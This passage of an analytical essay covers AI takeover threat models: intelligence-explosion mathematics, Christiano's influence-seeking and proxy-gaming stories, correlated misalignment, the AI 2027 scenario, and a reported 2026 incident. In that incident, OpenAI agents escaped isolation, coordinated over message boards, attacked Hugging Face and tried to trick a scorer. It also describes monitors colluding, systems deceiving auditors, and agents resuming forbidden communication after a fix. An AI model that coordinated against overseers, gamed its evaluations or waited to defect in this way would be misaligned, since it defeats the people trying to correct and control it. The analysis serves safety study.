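*A* = *R*^*r*

where *r* measures the returns to research. Once AI does all the research, the amount done each month is proportional to *A*, so *R* grows at the rate *A*.

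To double *A*, researchers must multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the previous one. But the AI researchers are also twice as productive as they were one doubling ago, so each doubling takes

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table shows the result if the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | First four doublings | Time until software is about 1,000 times better |
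|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 6, 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months | 20 months |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 6 months each | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 6, 12, 24 and 48 months | More than 500 years |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. When *r* is 2, the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and the tenth doubling takes only eight days. When *r* is 1, the two grow at the same rate and progress stays steady. When *r* is 0.5, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce and progress slows down.

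Suppose that in this model company B follows the same path as company A, three months behind, and *r* is 2. When A finishes its tenth doubling, B is finishing its fifth, so A's software is 32 times as good as B's. If *r* is 1, A's software is never more than about 1.4 times as good. High returns therefore support two steps of the argument for a single-system takeover, because they make progress sudden and turn a small lead in time into a large lead in ability, and perhaps into a decisive strategic advantage.

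Yudkowsky was right that steady growth requires *r* to be exactly 1, but growth stays nearly steady for a long time when *r* is close to 1. If the first doubling takes six months, a thousandfold improvement takes about 46 months when *r* is 1.1 and about 87 months when *r* is 0.9. Both are very fast by ordinary standards, but neither resembles an overnight takeover.

A low *r* does not rule out a sudden burst either, because full automation could greatly enlarge the workforce on the day it arrives. Frontier AI companies employ thousands of researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes up to eight hours, so those computers could do the work of about 20 million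 researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's models, and that OpenAI stops using its computers for anything else.

Suppose that *r* is 0.5, that a field has accumulated ten years' worth of research at its present pace, and that automation makes research 100 times faster overnight. Software first doubles in quality after about two and a half months. The second doubling takes about five months and the third about ten. Software becomes eight times better in less than a year and a half, but each later doubling takes longer still. The first company to automate would have a large lead, but its rivals would catch up as its own doublings grew longer. Such a burst would be dangerous mainly if software eight times better than today's were enough for a takeover.

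With *r* at 2, the model predicts that software becomes infinitely good after about 20.5 months, which cannot be right. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds that this prediction depends heavily on the form of the equations. Some plausible alternatives grow faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at any finite date. Ord argues that the important quantity is the generation time, which is how long it takes to go around the loop once and produce a better AI system. If each system takes the same time to build, growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however much better each system is than the last.

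Ord also notes that models of this kind describe a growing supply of labour more than growing intelligence. In them, more efficient software makes it possible to run more copies of an equally clever researcher. He considers this something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

### Estimates of the returns

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published estimates of *r* for AI software. They compared how fast the software had improved with how fast research effort had grown, which they measured by the number of people publishing papers in each field. Chan and colleagues report their central estimates as between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If the first doubling takes six months, software would become a thousand times better in about 38 months with an *r* of 1.2, and in about 21 months with an *r* of 1.9.

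Those figures are much more uncertain than they appear. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, so the data for the first two are compatible with an explosion that dies out.

A 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for Forethought, a research group, also drew on the history of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite it as finding that better software alone does not make progress accelerate. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress would slow, so an explosion depends on AI adding to the workforce.

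Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, turn Ho and Whitfill's estimates into a forecast. They start with a doubling time of four and a half months, about the present rate of software progress. After full automation, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. About 17 months later, progress would be ten times faster than it is today.

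The 76% is lower than the simple model would give because Chan and colleagues use figures in which twice as many researchers make progress about 2.6 times as fast. This is surprising because economists usually assume that twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress, since some duplicate each other's work. If twice as many researchers made exactly twice the progress, with the same overall returns of about 1.4, each doubling would take 82% as long as the one before, and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. However, the forecast leaves out any immediate gain from adding millions of AI researchers, which could shorten the time considerably.

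Chan and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the estimates of *r*. Computing power grew rapidly during the years the estimates cover, and some inventions, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help far more when computing power is plentiful. Some of the gains counted as software progress may therefore have come partly from more chips, which would make the estimates too high. The estimates also leave out most improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Economists have tested such equations on growth of a few per cent a year, so nobody knows whether the equations still hold when growth is many times faster.

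The estimates make an explosion a serious possibility once AI does all the research, if nothing else limits progress. They are too imprecise to show whether it would resemble the first row of the table or be much closer to the second.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that believers in an intelligence explosion have not come close to justifying the growth it requires. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that claims of such rapid growth need extraordinary evidence. He cites a famous 1960 model that extrapolated the growth of the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

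Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and the rest are warier and swim deeper. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of components on a computer chip doubled about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind this growth fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it.

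In those 43 years chip capacity doubled about 21 times, so keeping up the pace took only about 15% more research effort per doubling. That corresponds to an *r* of about 5. If each doubling had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated sharply. The comparison is too favorable to software, because the chip figures count spending on equipment as well as on people, and a software explosion would have to rely on roughly the same equipment throughout. But it shows that ideas can become much harder to find without preventing an explosion.

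Thorstad's point about how long growth can last is stronger. He takes the hypothesis to require a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and returns that start high may not stay high long enough to produce one. This is a gap in Good's argument as he states it, but takeover scenarios may need much less growth. If *r* were 2 for five doublings and then collapsed, AI software would still have become 32 times better in about 17 months, and we could not conclude from Thorstad's objection that this was safe.

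### What could hold the loop up

AI research involves more than thinking, and a single slow step can limit the whole process. If AI makes nine-tenths of a job instantaneous but cannot speed up the rest, the whole job goes only ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect a similar effect to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up in the parts that AI does well and then stalls. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve only by a factor of two.

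Computing power for experiments is probably the most important of these limits. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to the final training of the models it released. Chan and colleagues conclude that a software explosion could not happen if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models. More efficient software would not solve this, because it reduces the computing needed for experiments and for the largest models by the same proportion. The limit is much looser if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and they already use very small models to predict some properties of large ones. The available data do not show whether small experiments are enough.

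Some research also suggests that improved algorithms help the largest models most. By one estimate, they cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year for frontier models but only 1.5 for small ones. In the extreme case, a new algorithm would be of little use until there were enough chips to run it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that favor large models because they knew more chips were coming, and that they might find different ones if the supply stopped growing.

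If the computing power available for experiments turns out to limit AI progress, a takeoff could go only as fast as new chip factories and data centres are built, which takes years. That would make the gradual scenarios more likely. A single project could still become dominant, but it would have to own most of the world's chips, and its rivals would probably notice.

Training time also limits how fast AI could improve AI. The largest training runs can last three months or more, whereas the fastest explosion in the table soon requires a doubling every few days. Developers can partly avoid this limit by improving a finished model instead of training a new one, but how far that would take them is unknown. Ord's work suggests that the answer matters a great deal, because growth stays explosive only if the generation time keeps shrinking.

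The need for data makes a lopsided intelligence explosion more likely than a general one. In programming and mathematics, an AI system can make many attempts, check which ones work and learn from the results, whereas in biology it has to wait for cells to grow. AI might therefore become superhuman at writing software, including software for breaking into computers, while remaining unremarkable at running a factory. Such a system could do enormous damage without being able to replace the people who run its data centres. This would fit accumulative collapse better than the classic story of a machine that can do everything.

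### How much research AI does in 2026

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved, up from low single digits at the start of 2025. Chan and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that the share of its AI research and development that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Both figures are Anthropic's reports about its own work, so they deserve some caution.

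OpenAI's spending shows a similar rise. The company reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In an OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day by late August. Spending that high suggests that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure research output.

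Results on other tests are less impressive. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. METR also had six AI models work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each further 1%. The test was hard because the models started from a heavily optimised version. The Decoder reports that each model could spend up to $10,000 on computing and that AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

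*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) suggests a way to reconcile these results. It compares an AI agent to a robot that picks only the low-hanging apples. The robot can fill many baskets at first, but then it contributes almost nothing until someone builds one with a longer reach. A sharp rise in the share of work that AI does could therefore reflect either a series of expansions in the range of tasks it can do, which might continue, or a one-time gain from tasks already within its range.

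Automating a large share of AI research need not speed it up by a comparable amount. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 35% faster. The later stages of automation matter most because, by the same arithmetic, the speed-up would be tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. Chan and colleagues, citing Cunningham and colleagues, think that the productivity gains so far are too small to set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

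### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how close AI is to an acceleration that sustains itself, meaning one that would continue even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. They multiply three quantities together, and the product has to exceed 1:

- the returns to research, which they put at about 1, because the efficiency of AI software and the resources devoted to improving it have both roughly tripled each year
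- the increase in research effort from each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index
- the number of points gained when software efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7, which is roughly 6.5

Each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

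The best available figure is about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive, and over roughly the same period the company's models had gained 16 points. Sixteen successive 9% increases multiply productivity by about four. The true figure for that period is probably lower, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and engineers' work is only one part of research. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the benefit of each new point appears to be growing.

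The threshold is as uncertain as the 9%. If the returns to research were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, each point would have to add only about 8%, and AI would already have passed the threshold. This comparison is rough because the two sets of figures measure research effort differently, but it suggests that being below the threshold is not very reassuring.

If the calculation is right, AI was improving quickly in mid-2026 mainly because companies kept adding people and chips. Such progress would slow if the money ran out, and it leaves time for the scenarios in which many systems spread through the economy. The calculation does not show that progress will keep depending on adding people and chips. Two of the researchers who made it write in METR's note that they find none of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.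 Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, estimates at least a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop of AI improving AI with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to more improvement in the next generation of AI. An epidemic can pass that threshold while cases are still few, and AI research could likewise become self-amplifying before anyone sees it speed up. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, so speed alone is a poor warning sign.

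Better evidence would come from how AI companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much goes to those systems. A company that kept this information secret could know months before its rivals or any government that its progress was about to accelerate. A takeoff that looked fairly gradual from inside the company could then seem sudden to everyone else.

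## Many deployed systems that turn against people together

If AI improves over years instead of days, companies and governments will put many AI systems to work long before any one of them could defeat everyone else. The second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes how such a world could still end in sudden disaster.

The scenario begins in training, when developers search through huge numbers of possible behaviours and keep those that score well. While they are watching, a system that seeks influence for its own ends behaves just like one whose only goal is to help, because high scores lead developers to give it more responsibility.

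Christiano does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal that developers intend is a narrow target. But training changes a model gradually, so a model might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from scheming. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thinks it is possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

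Stricter testing may not remove these systems because, as in the treacherous turn, seeming honest is the best way to gain influence. Inspectors also need to understand the systems better than the systems understand the inspection. Once AI systems reason better than people, the inspectors will have to be AI systems produced by the same kind of training.

Companies then deploy the systems widely. At first the influence-seekers make money for their owners, give sensible advice and look harmless. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano adds that people would find this world increasingly hard to understand. The systems would be numerous and fast, with far more experience in their fields than any person. People now have to learn a good deal about a job before they can apply AI to it, but AI would probably take over that work too.

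Occasionally a system fails badly. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or an automated police system might seize resources to stop officials from shutting it down. People generally know that more failures are possible, but they cannot tell how large the danger is, and reducing it is expensive.

Eventually people depend on AI so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack weakens human control. A few systems fail, which deepens the crisis and pushes other systems into conditions their training did not cover. Frightened people make mistakes too. Influence-seeking systems stop cooperating, because they now have more to gain from controlling what comes after the crisis than from pleasing their owners. People can usually rebuild after a war or an industrial accident, but here they would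 face powerful systems they could not get rid of.

The loss of control could also be quiet. Military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces do not carry it out. Any response they attempted would depend on the same machines.

### Why they would defect at the same time

Christiano describes a crisis in which AI systems both malfunction and deliberately turn against people. Systems without hostile goals can still behave badly in unfamiliar conditions and disrupt each other, as trading programs did in the Flash Crash. The deliberate betrayal happens only if systems have been waiting for a good opportunity.

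A shock could lead many AI systems to betray people at once without any conspiracy. With the values used earlier, the employee steals only if her chance of success is above 75%. Suppose 100 AI systems have the same preferences about seizing power and each estimates its chance of success at 60%, so all of them behave well. If a war then raises that chance to 80%, all 100 have reason to defect on the same day, without having communicated. Each defection also makes the next more likely to succeed, because some of the people who might have stopped the next one are busy with the first.

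The systems defect together here because they have the same preferences and judge the odds the same way. If they differed, a few would probably move too early, and people would catch them and look for others.

### A hundred systems with a 1% risk each

Suppose a country relies on 100 AI systems, each with a 1% chance of being misaligned. The expected number of misaligned systems is one, whether or not the systems tend to be misaligned together. But the chance of a disaster involving all 100 depends almost entirely on how strong that tendency is.

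Suppose 100 deployed systems each have a 1% chance of being misaligned. If the risks are independent, the chance that all 100 are misaligned is 0.01^100, or 1 in 10^200. If developers made all 100 by adapting one trained base model to different jobs, the systems could share a single flaw. In the simplest case, there is a 1% chance that all are misaligned and a 99% chance that none is.

| How the 100 systems are related | Expected number misaligned | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least ten | Chance of all 100 |
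|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1 | 63% | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10^200 |
| Ten independent base models, ten systems on each | 1 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 1 in 10^20 |
| One base model | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The table also shows why correlation makes warnings rarer. If the systems were independent, people would more likely than not have a misaligned one to discover and study while the other 99 still worked. Systems that share one base model would usually have no problem, but any problem would affect all of them at once.

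Ten base models seem almost as safe as 100 independent systems, but only if the companies' mistakes are independent. Carlsmith expects some correlation to persist between successive generations of AI, between differently adapted versions of a model, and between companies that use similar training methods. Suppose that half of each system's 1% risk comes from a method that the whole industry uses. The chance that all 100 are misaligned is then about 0.5%, however many companies there are. The average reliability of AI systems is therefore a poor measure of this danger, which depends mainly on how much of the risk they share.

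AI systems that share a flaw will not necessarily act together. If each copy of a system wants power for itself, the copies would be rivals. Carlsmith compares such copies to clones of a ruthless egoist.

### Two detailed stories

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, AI systems first turn against people together inside one company. By September 2027, a fictional American laboratory called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of its model Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. The copies do most of the company's research, including the design of their successor. OpenBrain wants this successor to follow the company's rules, but Agent-4 plans to make it loyal to Agent-4.

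OpenBrain's researchers find evidence of this, and the story then has two endings. In one, the company slows down and replaces Agent-4 with models that are easier to inspect. In the other, fear of a Chinese rival keeps the project going. Agent-4's successor wins the government's trust, spreads through the economy and the armed forces, and makes a deal with its equally misaligned Chinese counterpart. Most of humanity dies in 2030, once the AI systems no longer need people.

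Another group of stories starts from Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, which forecasts AI progress from the growth of computing power. In this model, progress is fast but continuous, so no single system can get far ahead of the others. Over a few years, people hand much of the economy to millions of AI assistants of roughly human ability.

Kokotajlo, who also helped develop these stories, imagines that between three and ten companies would each train a large base model. If a company adapted its model to different jobs mainly by giving it instructions, all the copies would keep similar values, so the missile-defence AI and the traffic AI would belong to the same faction. If each job required a lot of further training, the factions might be smaller and more varied, leaving people more room to bargain.

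People might see the danger and still keep giving AI more power. The stories compare them to Native American leaders who asked the British or the French for help in local wars. Each alliance made sense to the leader who was losing, and the other side then needed a European ally too. A government could likewise give AI control of a little more of its army because a rival had just done so. In the hopeful version, AI factions with different values find it useful to keep laws and property rights, and people survive as a poor minority under their protection. Kokotajlo gave this about a 5% chance.

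The two accounts depend on correlation between AI systems in different ways. In *AI 2027*, one company's mistake is enough to produce hundreds of thousands of misaligned AI workers, which can cooperate with almost no effort. In the compute-centric stories, several companies must make serious mistakes at about the same time, and the resulting AI factions must then prefer a deal with each other to a deal with people. However, *AI 2027* also includes a bargain between two different AI systems, so its bad ending requires failures at more than one company.

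People also have different chances to intervene in these scenarios. In *AI 2027*, a small committee could have stopped Agent-4 at a particular meeting. In the compute-centric stories, thousands of separate decisions transfer power, and many of them look reasonable at the time.

### A lone winner as the extreme case

Carlsmith uses the term "global vulnerability conditions" for situations in which people stay in charge only while AI systems hold back or people manage to restrain them. He treats a single system that can defeat everyone as the extreme case, and finds the broader danger harder to avoid. The threat could come from one system, from several that cooperate, or from several that rebel separately.

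Preventing a single superintelligence from gaining a decisive advantage may expose people to another version of the same danger. Carlsmith's hope of doing so depends on having other powerful AI systems to guard the superintelligence, secure computers and find flaws in its work. People would then depend on the guards, and the situation would be dire if the guards joined the system they were guarding or stopped working for people.

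A takeover by many systems requires more to go wrong than a takeover by one. For a coordinated takeover, the systems must all be misaligned, able to cooperate and willing to share the power they gain. They must also prefer that bargain to one that leaves people with a meaningful share of power. If they rebel separately, the rebellions must come so close together that people cannot deal with the first before the next begins. But copies of one model might overcome several of these obstacles at once, since they are likely to share goals and may not need to bargain.

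### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents cooperated without permission. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task using software tools. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

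About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. OpenAI told METR that the internal model was for research and that it had not planned to release it.

The agents seem to have wanted to pass the test. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into by the permitted method, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the answers, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

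The incident is good evidence that copies of a model can organise themselves on a large scale. Agents divided up the work, gave each other assignments and set rules for who could change shared files. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents often understood cryptic messages immediately, and METR suggests this may be because they were similar models working on similar tasks. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, which suggests they were not rivals in the way Carlsmith's selfish copies would be.

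It also shows that copies can share a mistake. Hundreds of the agents had read the same research paper about the test and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check their methods. They spent days trying to get around that check, but OpenAI was not using one, so they could have cheated successfully with the answers they already had.

The agents cooperated imperfectly. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another impersonated a colleague by accident. At least one judged the attack malicious and refused to take part. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the message board. But METR counted 533 agents as active on it shortly before the attack, and more than 90% of them soon joined the attack. Similar agents behaved similarly once they were in the same situation, which is the kind of correlation that Christiano's story requires.

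The incident shows much less about lasting goals. Christiano's influence-seekers behave well for years and wait for a crisis, whereas these agents broke the rules within days for a test score. Activity on the board fell sharply after many of their runs ended. The agents that sacrificed their own chances often believed they had none left, because they thought an answer they had seen would disqualify them. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some circumstances, which could explain some of the teamwork without any loyalty to other copies.

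METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. In a separate presentation, OpenAI said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators examined neither claim, so the full pattern may be more worrying, or easier to explain, than the week they studied.

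### AI systems that check one another

An objection to Christiano's story is that the systems would not all be on the same side. One company's AI could monitor another's, and a loyal system would have good reason to report a disloyal one. If each had an independent 1% chance of being misaligned, there would be only a 1 in 10,000 chance that both were.

That calculation fails if the two systems share a flaw or if the monitor is easy to win over. A monitor can help with a takeover just by approving an action that it recognises as harmful. In the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol was a different model from most of the attackers, but some of its copies joined them anyway.

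The investigation had the same problem. The transcripts were too long for people to read in the time available, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Its analysis often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and in one case did not make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out. Because the model was itself one of the suspects, relying on it weakened the investigation, even if it was honest.

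OpenAI made both models, so this evidence does not show that checks between companies would fail. A monitor trained by another company using different methods might have behaved better. Simpler safeguards might have worked too. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block GPT-5.6 Sol from hacking, and METR thinks those filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions.

Carlsmith suggests relying partly on narrow AI systems that have no long-term goals, since many security jobs, such as looking for flaws in code, don't require any. People and ordinary software can also help. Such a monitor may be less intelligent than the system it watches, but it has less to gain from joining a rebellion. The best check is therefore probably something built very differently from the most capable model, rather than a second copy of it or even its closest competitor.

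### Warning shots

Another objection is that people would first see warning shots, accidents serious enough to reveal the danger but small enough to recover from, and change course. If systems became misaligned at different times, some would probably try to seize power before they could keep it. Governments seem unlikely to keep handing over armies and power stations to AI through a series of worsening accidents. Nuclear powers showed similar restraint after 1945, when they did not use their new weapons in every war where these might have brought an advantage.

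Christiano suggests in *What failure looks like* that if people fix every small failure promptly, they may never have a medium-sized one that persuades them to invest in a deeper solution. Meanwhile they give the systems more responsibility, and the next failure could be too large to recover from.

Quick fixes can also hide a problem. If developers train a system not to lie by correcting the lies they catch, it may learn to avoid only the kinds they can detect. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 until the warning signs disappear, but Agent-4's goals stay the same.

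The events before the Hugging Face attack are a milder example. In late June, agents had control of a software store inside OpenAI and were using it to exchange messages. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI paused some of its tests, fixed the weakness that had given the agents control, and replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased their messages. The tests resumed on 7 July, but the repairs had not changed the models' tendency to misuse the software. By the next day, the new agents were communicating without permission again, through a different feature of the same software.

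The attack that followed was a much more obvious warning. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), written by one of the investigators, calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That may be too pessimistic, since agents will probably continue to misbehave in clumsy, highly visible ways as long as they keep making mistakes like the ones in July. But the number of warnings matters less than how people respond to them, and the repair prompted by a warning in early July lasted about a day.

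One proposal is an amnesty to encourage misaligned systems to come forward before a crisis. In the compute-centric stories, a company or government offers any AI that admits to having the wrong goals some of what it wants. A system that could easily take over alone would have no reason to accept, but a weaker one might accept if its only other option was to join a rebellion that could fail. Researchers could then study it and recall the other copies of the model. Kokotajlo mainly doubted whether people would keep their promise, because an AI has no legal way to enforce it and a frightened public might demand that the government break it.

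Developers can also test whether a fix addresses the underlying problem. After training a model to stop one kind of cheating, they can look for other kinds they did not train against. A drop in those would be better evidence than a drop in the behaviour they punished, although a system that knew about the wider test could still hide its goals.

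## Systems that pursue what can be measured, under competitive pressure

The first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a catastrophe in which AI systems do what developers trained them to do. They improve some measurable result, but that result is only a proxy for what people want. The catastrophe doesn't require any system to hide its goals or wait for a crisis.

Christiano distinguishes goals that can be pursued by trial and error from goals that can't, because there is no quick way to score each attempt. Someone trying to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and keep whichever works best, but this method isn't available to someone helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. Reported life satisfaction is likewise easier to measure than a good life, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources.

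People already find the measurable half of each pair easier to pursue, and machine learning widens the gap because it can search far more strategies than a person can. Suppose that one policing policy in a thousand lowers reported crime by discouraging victims from reporting it, and that these policies score better than any that reduce actual crime. A police chief who tries ten policies has about a 1% chance of finding one. An AI system that tries 10,000 in simulation is almost certain to find one, and it will keep the policy because nothing else scores as well.

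### A police force judged on reported crime

Scott Alexander, in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, imagines a robot policeman programmed to reduce the crime rate. It makes crimes as hard as possible to report, then deceives everyone involved so they don't close the loophole. A real city would presumably notice the first trick and respond, so the example is more informative if we imagine several rounds of tricks and responses.

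Suppose a city has 10,000 crimes a year, victims report 5,000 of them, and an AI system takes over the running of the police.

| Round | What the city measures | The shortcut | The city's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crimes that victims report | Long forms and closed front desks. Reports fall to 3,000, but there are still 10,000 crimes | Ask a random sample of residents whether they have been victims |
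| 2 | Reports and the survey | Friendly messages that persuade people they lost what a thief took | Compare the results with insurance and hospital records |
| 3 | Reports, the survey and the records | A deal in which insurers reward customers who don't make claims | Train an AI auditor to look for anything suspicious |
| 4 | All of these and the auditor's findings | Whatever misconduct the auditor has not learned to recognise | Nobody can think of one |

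The corrections help. If the survey rules out 99 of every 100 shortcuts, only one policy in 100,000 is still a shortcut, and a system that tries 10,000 policies has about a 10% chance of finding one. But a system that tries a million is again almost certain to find one. A hundredfold increase in search therefore cancels the survey's benefit, and the shortcuts that remain are the ones the survey's designers didn't think of.

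Christiano expects people to manage the problem for a while by improving their measures and banning the worst abuses. Eventually this work becomes too difficult, so they give it to AI systems that also learn by trial and error from measurable results. By then, millions of systems are doing well on the existing measures, and their combined efforts work against any large reform.

Christiano expects something similar throughout society, with companies raising profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors who want to improve the world end up surrounded by advisers who convince them that they have. People do get richer for a time, so even well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, he compared the AI workforce to 100 billion employees. People would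 have nobody else to do the work. Almost everyone doing any work would oppose undoing the change, and the AI workforce could prevent it.

The police example also exposes a weakness in the argument. A burglary victim knows that her television is gone, whatever the statistics show, and she can tell her neighbours and vote against the mayor. Gaming a measure is harder when the people affected can see the truth for themselves. Christiano's account is more convincing when they can't, as with a pension fund's real prospects or a country's defences against a kind of war that nobody has fought.

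### Auditing the auditors

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) concentrates on those harder cases. In the story, AI systems run factories and warehouses, invest money, and help the American military choose its drones. Soon nobody can tell by studying a factory design whether it is good, so people judge by results instead, such as dividends, popular products and war games in which their cities survive.

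Some systems cheat early on. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme because the balance looks excellent until the client tries to withdraw it. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports a very good quarter without matching revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city, but they corrupt the communications from it so that all seems well.

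These failures are fairly easy to fix. Developers penalise a system heavily if anyone discovers a fraud, even years afterwards. They audit the auditors and add satellites, cameras and other sensors, so that a system would have to fool all of them at once. The systems learn to avoid any misconduct that people will ever find out about. As long as people can find out about most things, this is nearly the same as behaving well.

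People can find out about less and less. Factories mostly make parts for other factories, and machines build and install the sensors. An inspector who takes a factory apart finds components she can't identify, and has to ask another AI system whether they are for ordinary products or weapons. Ordinary AI auditors report no problem. Auditors trained to be more sceptical always report one, but can't demonstrate it in a way that people understand, so people start to ignore them. In the end the systems seize the sensors and data centres, replace the data so that every report is perfect, and kill or stop anyone who tries to intervene.

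A reader asked why no inspector AI would expose the plan, since it could earn a large reward for doing so. Christiano replied that the plan must consist of steps that don't look harmful to people even after someone has pointed out every flaw. This is a demanding assumption, because one demonstration that people could check would be enough to expose the plan. An inspector might show them a camera that displays an empty room while somebody is standing in it, but this would reveal only tampering that had already begun, and in the story the sensors work properly until the systems seize them.

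Christiano does not present the story as his forecast. In it, alignment is harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expects, each to a degree that he thought had perhaps a 10 to 20% chance. He also thinks one of its least realistic features is that every system ends up pursuing good reports rather than some unrelated goal. The story takes about three years to go from a somewhat strange world to the end, and he thinks it would be much less frightening over a longer period because people would have more time to solve the problem.

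### What gamed tests show so far

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is recent evidence that AI systems game the measures people use to judge them. METR's investigators found that OpenAI's agents usually joined the attack to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents already had the answers to their test but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. As in the second round of the police example, they looked for a way around a correction, though here they only expected one. This did far more harm than handing in the answers would have done.

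This evidence covers only the early part of Christiano's story. The agents had unusually strong reasons to cheat because many of their tasks couldn't be done by the permitted method. They also cheated conspicuously, and people worked out much of what happened within weeks. The incident suggests that a stricter check can lead to more elaborate cheating. It doesn't show that the cheating eventually becomes undetectable, or that the same thing would happen across an economy in which customers, competitors and courts have some independent view of the results.

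### The Production Web

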